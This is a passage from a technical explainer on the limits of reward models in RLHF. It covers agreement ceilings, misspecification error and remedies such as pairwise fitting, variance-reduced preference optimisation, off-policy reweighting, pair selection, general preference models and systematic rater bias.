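|---|---|---|
| 57% of pairs are coin tosses, the rest unanimous | 71% | 71% |
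| Opinion splits 83 to 17 on every pair | 83% | 92% |

A model at 65.7% could therefore be 6 points below the ceiling or 26, and the average agreement rate doesn't show which.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between graphic designs, uses a different ceiling. Five people rate each pair, and the ceiling is the average share who vote with the majority. That share is 0.741, only slightly above the 0.69 that five people tossing coins would average. The paper describes the ceiling as one rater's accuracy against the other four, but the formula also counts the rater's own vote. For a 3–2 split, the formula gives 0.6, whereas comparing each rater with the other four would give an average of 0.3 if ties count as half.

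The agreement rate also depends on how people label. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with doctorates ranked research reports independently and agreed 63% of the time. After they discussed their rankings of the same reports, agreement rose to about 85%.

A reward model can keep improving even when there is a real ceiling on its accuracy. In the noisy experiments by Aouad and colleagues, even the gold model would have matched only 66% of the labels, but the fitted rewards kept producing better selections as n grew, because random errors average out.

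Accuracy can also plateau below the limit set by noisy labels. On a benchmark of choices by Chatbot Arena users, the earlier open reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues list scored between 59% and 64%, which could easily have been mistaken for that limit. Their own 8B model scored 77%. Unless its training data overlapped with the test, a reward model can learn much of what had looked like noise.

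## Which changes reduce the error that more data cannot?

If a reward model has stopped improving because of misspecification, the developer has to change the reward class, the training target, the pairs or the choice model. Disagreement-based regression, pessimism and drawing from the top 1/M limit the damage from approximation error. Most of the changes below are meant to reduce that error, but one reduces only the estimation error.

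### A reward class that grows with the data

Suppose a linear class with d features has a squared approximation error of 0.002/d and an estimation error of 5d/n. With 20 features, their sum is the earlier curve, 100/n + 0.0001. For a given n, the sum is smallest when d is 0.02√n.

| Comparisons n | Best number of features | Total error with that number | Total error with 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
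| 10,000 | 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| 100,000,000 | 200 | 0.000020 | 0.000101 |

A model class that gains features as the data grows has no error floor, but its error falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of preference pairs, because each new feature adds a weight to estimate. If the approximation error fell as 1/d² rather than 1/d, where d is the number of features, the total error would fall as n^(−2/3). A developer doesn't know in advance how fast the approximation error falls, but can fit classes of several sizes and keep the one with the lowest log loss on held-out pairs.

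A smaller average error does not guarantee better choices. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) considers a learner that tries options, sees noisy rewards and has to pick a good option. Let γ(d) be the worst-case error of the best linear reward that uses the first d features. This error never rises as d grows. But with a number of samples polynomial in d, the learner can only guarantee a choice within about √d·γ(d) of the best, and in some hard cases doing better takes far more samples. If γ(d) falls only as 1/√d, extra features do not improve this guarantee.

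A larger class can also generalise worse from the same preference pairs. The bound of Pukdee and colleagues divides the estimation error by the connectivity degree λ_conn. This degree is a minimum over all pairs of functions in the class, so adding functions can lower it but never raise it.

The developer can also enlarge the model class by adding an input, such as the labeller's identity, which removes one source of hidden context. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) lets every user have different preferences but builds them from R shared patterns. For 10,000 users and 100 items, this reduces the number of parameters from 49.5 million to 14,950·R. The bound on the root mean square error grows as √R, so using more patterns requires more comparisons to keep the same bound.

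A class of single reward functions, however large, cannot reproduce a preference cycle. It also cannot recover the strength of a preference if the labels contain no information about that strength.

### Differences between responses to one prompt

When labellers give numerical ratings, a developer can fit the ratings (pointwise) or the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt (pairwise). Suppose two responses to an easy prompt have lengths 3 and 4 and ratings 8 and 7, while two responses to a hard prompt have lengths 1 and 2 and ratings 3 and 2. For both prompts, the longer response is rated 1 point lower. But a straight line fitted to all four ratings gives length a weight of +1.8, because the easy prompt has longer responses and higher ratings. Fitting the differences gives the correct weight, −1.

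Lee and colleagues prove bounds for both methods when the true reward is a member of the class plus an arbitrary term for each prompt. Suppose there are m prompts with k rated responses each. Let A be the squared approximation error of the class, B its largest reward, S the largest rating and v the variance of the rating noise. For a finite class F, the squared reward error is at most, up to constants in the brackets,

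pointwise: 2A + [(B² + B·S)/m + v/(mk)] · log(|F|/δ)

pairwise: [B²/m + (B·S + v)/(mk)] · log(|F|/δ).

The pairwise fit removes A and also divides the B·S term by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts. With B = 1, S = 10, v = 1, 800 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, the bracket is 0.0139 for the pointwise fit and 0.0030 for the pairwise fit. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which the pointwise fit keeps choosing a worse response, while the pairwise fit's chance of doing so falls exponentially as the number of prompts grows.

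For linear classes, the pairwise fit can have the larger variance. Its bound is of order

v·d_c/(mk) + S²·α_c²·d_c/(mk)²,

where d_c is the number of directions in which responses to one prompt differ. The factor α_c is large when a few differences are much bigger than the typical one. The pointwise bound has the same form with d and α₀, which describe the features themselves, plus A and other terms due to misspecification. Suppose the only feature equals 2 for 1% of responses and 1 for the rest. Then α_c² is about 50 and α₀² is about 4, because few pairs show any difference, while every rating helps to determine the weight.

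In Lee and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, with 200 prompts and 8 responses each, the pointwise fit had lower regret than the pairwise fit when there was no prompt-only term, but higher regret when that term was large. They then fitted rewards that were linear in a language model's features, using 800 training prompts and ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, the pairwise fit had lower regret for all three reward models. With 512 responses, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

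This change can't correct an error that differs between responses to the same prompt. It also discards information about which prompts received better answers, and that information can help when a developer selects from a pool of many prompts. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same variance trade-off applies to the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Correcting for the pairs that were drawn

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use the reference policy to make a misspecified fit less noisy. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation, first trains a more flexible auxiliary model to predict preferences. It then fits the ordinary reward model, or a DPO policy, by minimising the average of

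(loss on the actual label) − (expected loss on the same pair) + (expected loss on new pairs from the reference policy),

where the auxiliary model supplies the preference probabilities for both expected losses. If the labelled pairs also came from the reference policy, the last two terms have the same mean and cancel. In a finite sample, their difference corrects for labelled pairs that are unrepresentative by chance.

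In the length example, suppose the long answer is equally likely to be B, which is correct, or C, which is wrong. Among 10,000 comparisons with the short answer A, the number of A–B pairs typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, which shifts the fitted weight on length. With a perfect auxiliary model, the correction removes this source of noise and reduces the standard error from 0.020 to 0.016. The weight still converges to −0.30, so the approximation error is unchanged.

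Ye and colleagues prove this pattern in general. For large n, if the auxiliary model's error goes to zero, the corrected fit's variance is no larger than the ordinary fit's. If the reward model is correctly specified, the two variances are equal, because the expected gradient is then zero for every pair and an unrepresentative mix does no harm. They also conclude that the policy's expected regret falls, using a formula in which regret is a fixed term for misspecification plus a term proportional to the variance. This formula seems to omit the effect of the fit's bias, which they bound by order d/n. With a misspecified fit, a small change in the weights usually changes the policy's true reward in proportion, so the bias can matter as much as the variance.

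In their main experiment on HH-RLHF, GPT-4o-mini preferred the corrected policy's responses to DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on sampling temperature. They attribute the modest gain on a summarisation dataset to a poor model of the reference policy. A win rate near 80% is surprisingly large for a method that only reduces variance, so the correction may also have changed what the fit converges to. If the labelled pairs did not come from the assumed reference policy, the last two terms do not cancel, but with an accurate auxiliary model the first two do, and the fit approaches the KL projection for the new pairs.

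A developer could use this by drawing the new pairs from the current policy, but the result would depend on the auxiliary model being accurate on that policy's responses. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar correction directly to the probability that people prefer a policy's responses. Its bound compares the learned policy with the best available one and does not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

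### Reweighting towards the current policy

As training changes the policy, the best member of the reward class changes too. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore alternates between training the policy with PPO and refitting the reward model to the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the new policy is more likely to produce. In the next round, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of the original reference policy.

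The exact weights can make most of the data nearly useless. In the earlier example with weights of up to 2,500, the mean squared weight is 638, so 300,000 comparisons are about as informative as 470 unweighted ones.

To avoid this, the language-model experiments flatten the weights almost completely. They first cap each weight at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times as likely gets a weight of 1.002, and one that has become a million times less likely gets 0.986. The method still beat ordinary PPO. In summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, its win rate against reference summaries was 73.6% after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for PPO, as judged by a gold reward model. A test with one random seed separates the parts of the method:

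| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the updated KL penalty and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the updated KL penalty. Refitting the reward model adds 1 to 4 points, while the standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment was 2 to 3 points. The better evidence for reweighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. There the method used the full weights and came close to the best policy in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stopped improving.

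Reweighting doesn't enlarge the model class, so a length-only reward still can't distinguish B from C. Reweighting also can't supply information about responses that no labeller has seen. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the amount of data any method needs from a fixed dataset grows with the target policy's coverage. Labelling the current policy's responses can improve coverage as the policy improves. But the paper also cites a result that even a learner that collects new data may need a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage, because the starting policy may almost never produce the best response.

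### Choosing which pairs to compare

The developer can also move the KL projection by choosing different pairs. When pairs are built from best-of-N drafts, N affects both the target and how easily the model can learn it. Pukdee and colleagues showed that if the rejected response is a separate draw, the learned reward is close to (N − 1)·log F, where F is again the share of drafts no better than the response. A larger N widens every gap, so the model can make larger errors without getting the order wrong. But it also concentrates the comparisons on the best drafts, and the connectivity degree, λ_conn, can fall exponentially in N. The estimation part of their bound on the ordering error is proportional to 1/(N²·λ_conn), so an exponential fall in λ_conn eventually outweighs the benefit of wider gaps.

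In synthetic tests, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The first option needs a quarter as many pairs but twice as many drafts. A large N therefore suits a developer with few labels, and a small N suits one whose main cost is generating drafts. In the real data, however, small values of N did not overtake large ones.

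The source of the drafts also matters. Pukdee and colleagues recommend putting more drafts between the responses that the model most needs to distinguish. When the rejected response is drawn separately, this widens gaps far more near the bottom of the ranking than near the top. If the rejected response is instead the worst of N separate drafts, the effect is equally large at both ends.

In tests with N = 4, adding low-scoring drafts raised accuracy on a safety dataset and adding high-scoring ones lowered it. This fits the recommendation, because mediocre answers lie between harmful and acceptable ones. For DPO, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) found that random pairs of responses worked better in several cases than pairs made from the best and worst of six.

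Developers can also choose pairs by looking for likely mistakes. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) request labels where the reward model and the language model disagree most. They standardise a response's reward and its log probability within each prompt and use the difference as a conflict score. In a helpfulness test, the gold reward was −2.32 without new labels, 1.03 with labels for random responses and 3.36 with the same number of labels for high-conflict responses. The labels came from a stronger reward model, not from people. Stricter thresholds selected fewer responses and gave better results, but results also improved as the random sets of matching size shrank, which better targeting can't explain.

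Better comparison pairs do not remove the limits of the reward class. A best-of-N target still measures a response's rank among the drafts, not how strongly people prefer it.

### Replacing the reward with a general preference model

A general preference model predicts which of two responses people will prefer without requiring each to have a single score, so it can represent cycles. The simplest version evaluates every pair separately, so comparing K responses takes about K² evaluations. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reduces this to about K by turning each response into a vector once and computing preferences from the vectors. For example, three responses can be equally spaced around a circle, with the log-odds of preferring one to another equal to 0.8 times the sine of the angle between them. Each response then beats the next with probability two thirds, as in the earlier cycle.

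The extra flexibility requires more data. For 100 items, the Bradley–Terry model has 99 free parameters, a model with two-dimensional vectors has 197, and an unrestricted table of preferences has 4,950. With 4,096 known features, an unrestricted model that is linear in products of features from the two responses has about 8.4 million parameters, far more than the 300,000 comparisons in the earlier examples. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) studies models between these extremes and proves an error bound that rises with the rank of the preference matrix, which corresponds to the number of dimensions in the vectors. It also shows that no method can achieve a better rate in general.

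The developer also needs a new definition of the best policy, since there is no reward to maximise. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes the Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy may not have the highest average reward, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. For example, if one policy earns a reward of 10 in a fifth of cases and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 1, the first has twice the average reward, but people prefer the second 58% of the time.

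Finding such a policy from a fixed dataset requires much better coverage. Suppose labellers compare only responses A and B, and each wins half the time. In one world, A beats a third response C 60% of the time and B beats it 10% of the time, so always giving A is the Nash policy. In another world, A and B are swapped. The data are the same in both worlds, and any policy the developer chooses will lose to some response at least 56% of the time in one of them. The Bradley–Terry model rules out both worlds because it requires responses that tie with each other to do equally well against C.

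*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves in general that covering the Nash policy is not enough, even if the developer has a small class of preference models that contains the true one. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) shows for a broader class of games that the data must cover the Nash policy against every possible opponent. For language models, *REBEL* (2024) points out that this means covering every response any policy might give, and conjectures that allowing general preferences makes this necessary. If the reference policy gives some response once in 10,000 draws, the coverage measure is at least 10,000, even if the Nash policy never gives that response. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) finds the same dependence on coverage for methods that select among sampled responses.

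A general preference model still can't tell a weak preference from a strong one when everyone simply votes for their favourite.

### Labels with a systematic bias

All of these changes rely on the labels as evidence of what people actually prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers labels that shift systematically with the labeller's state at the time. If the shift changes a learned reward gap by Δ, KL-regularised training multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by e^(ηΔ). At η = 5, a shift of 0.4 in favour of one response multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 7.4. The size of this effect in real systems is unknown. More labels collected under the same conditions would reproduce the bias, so detecting it requires labels from other people or conditions.
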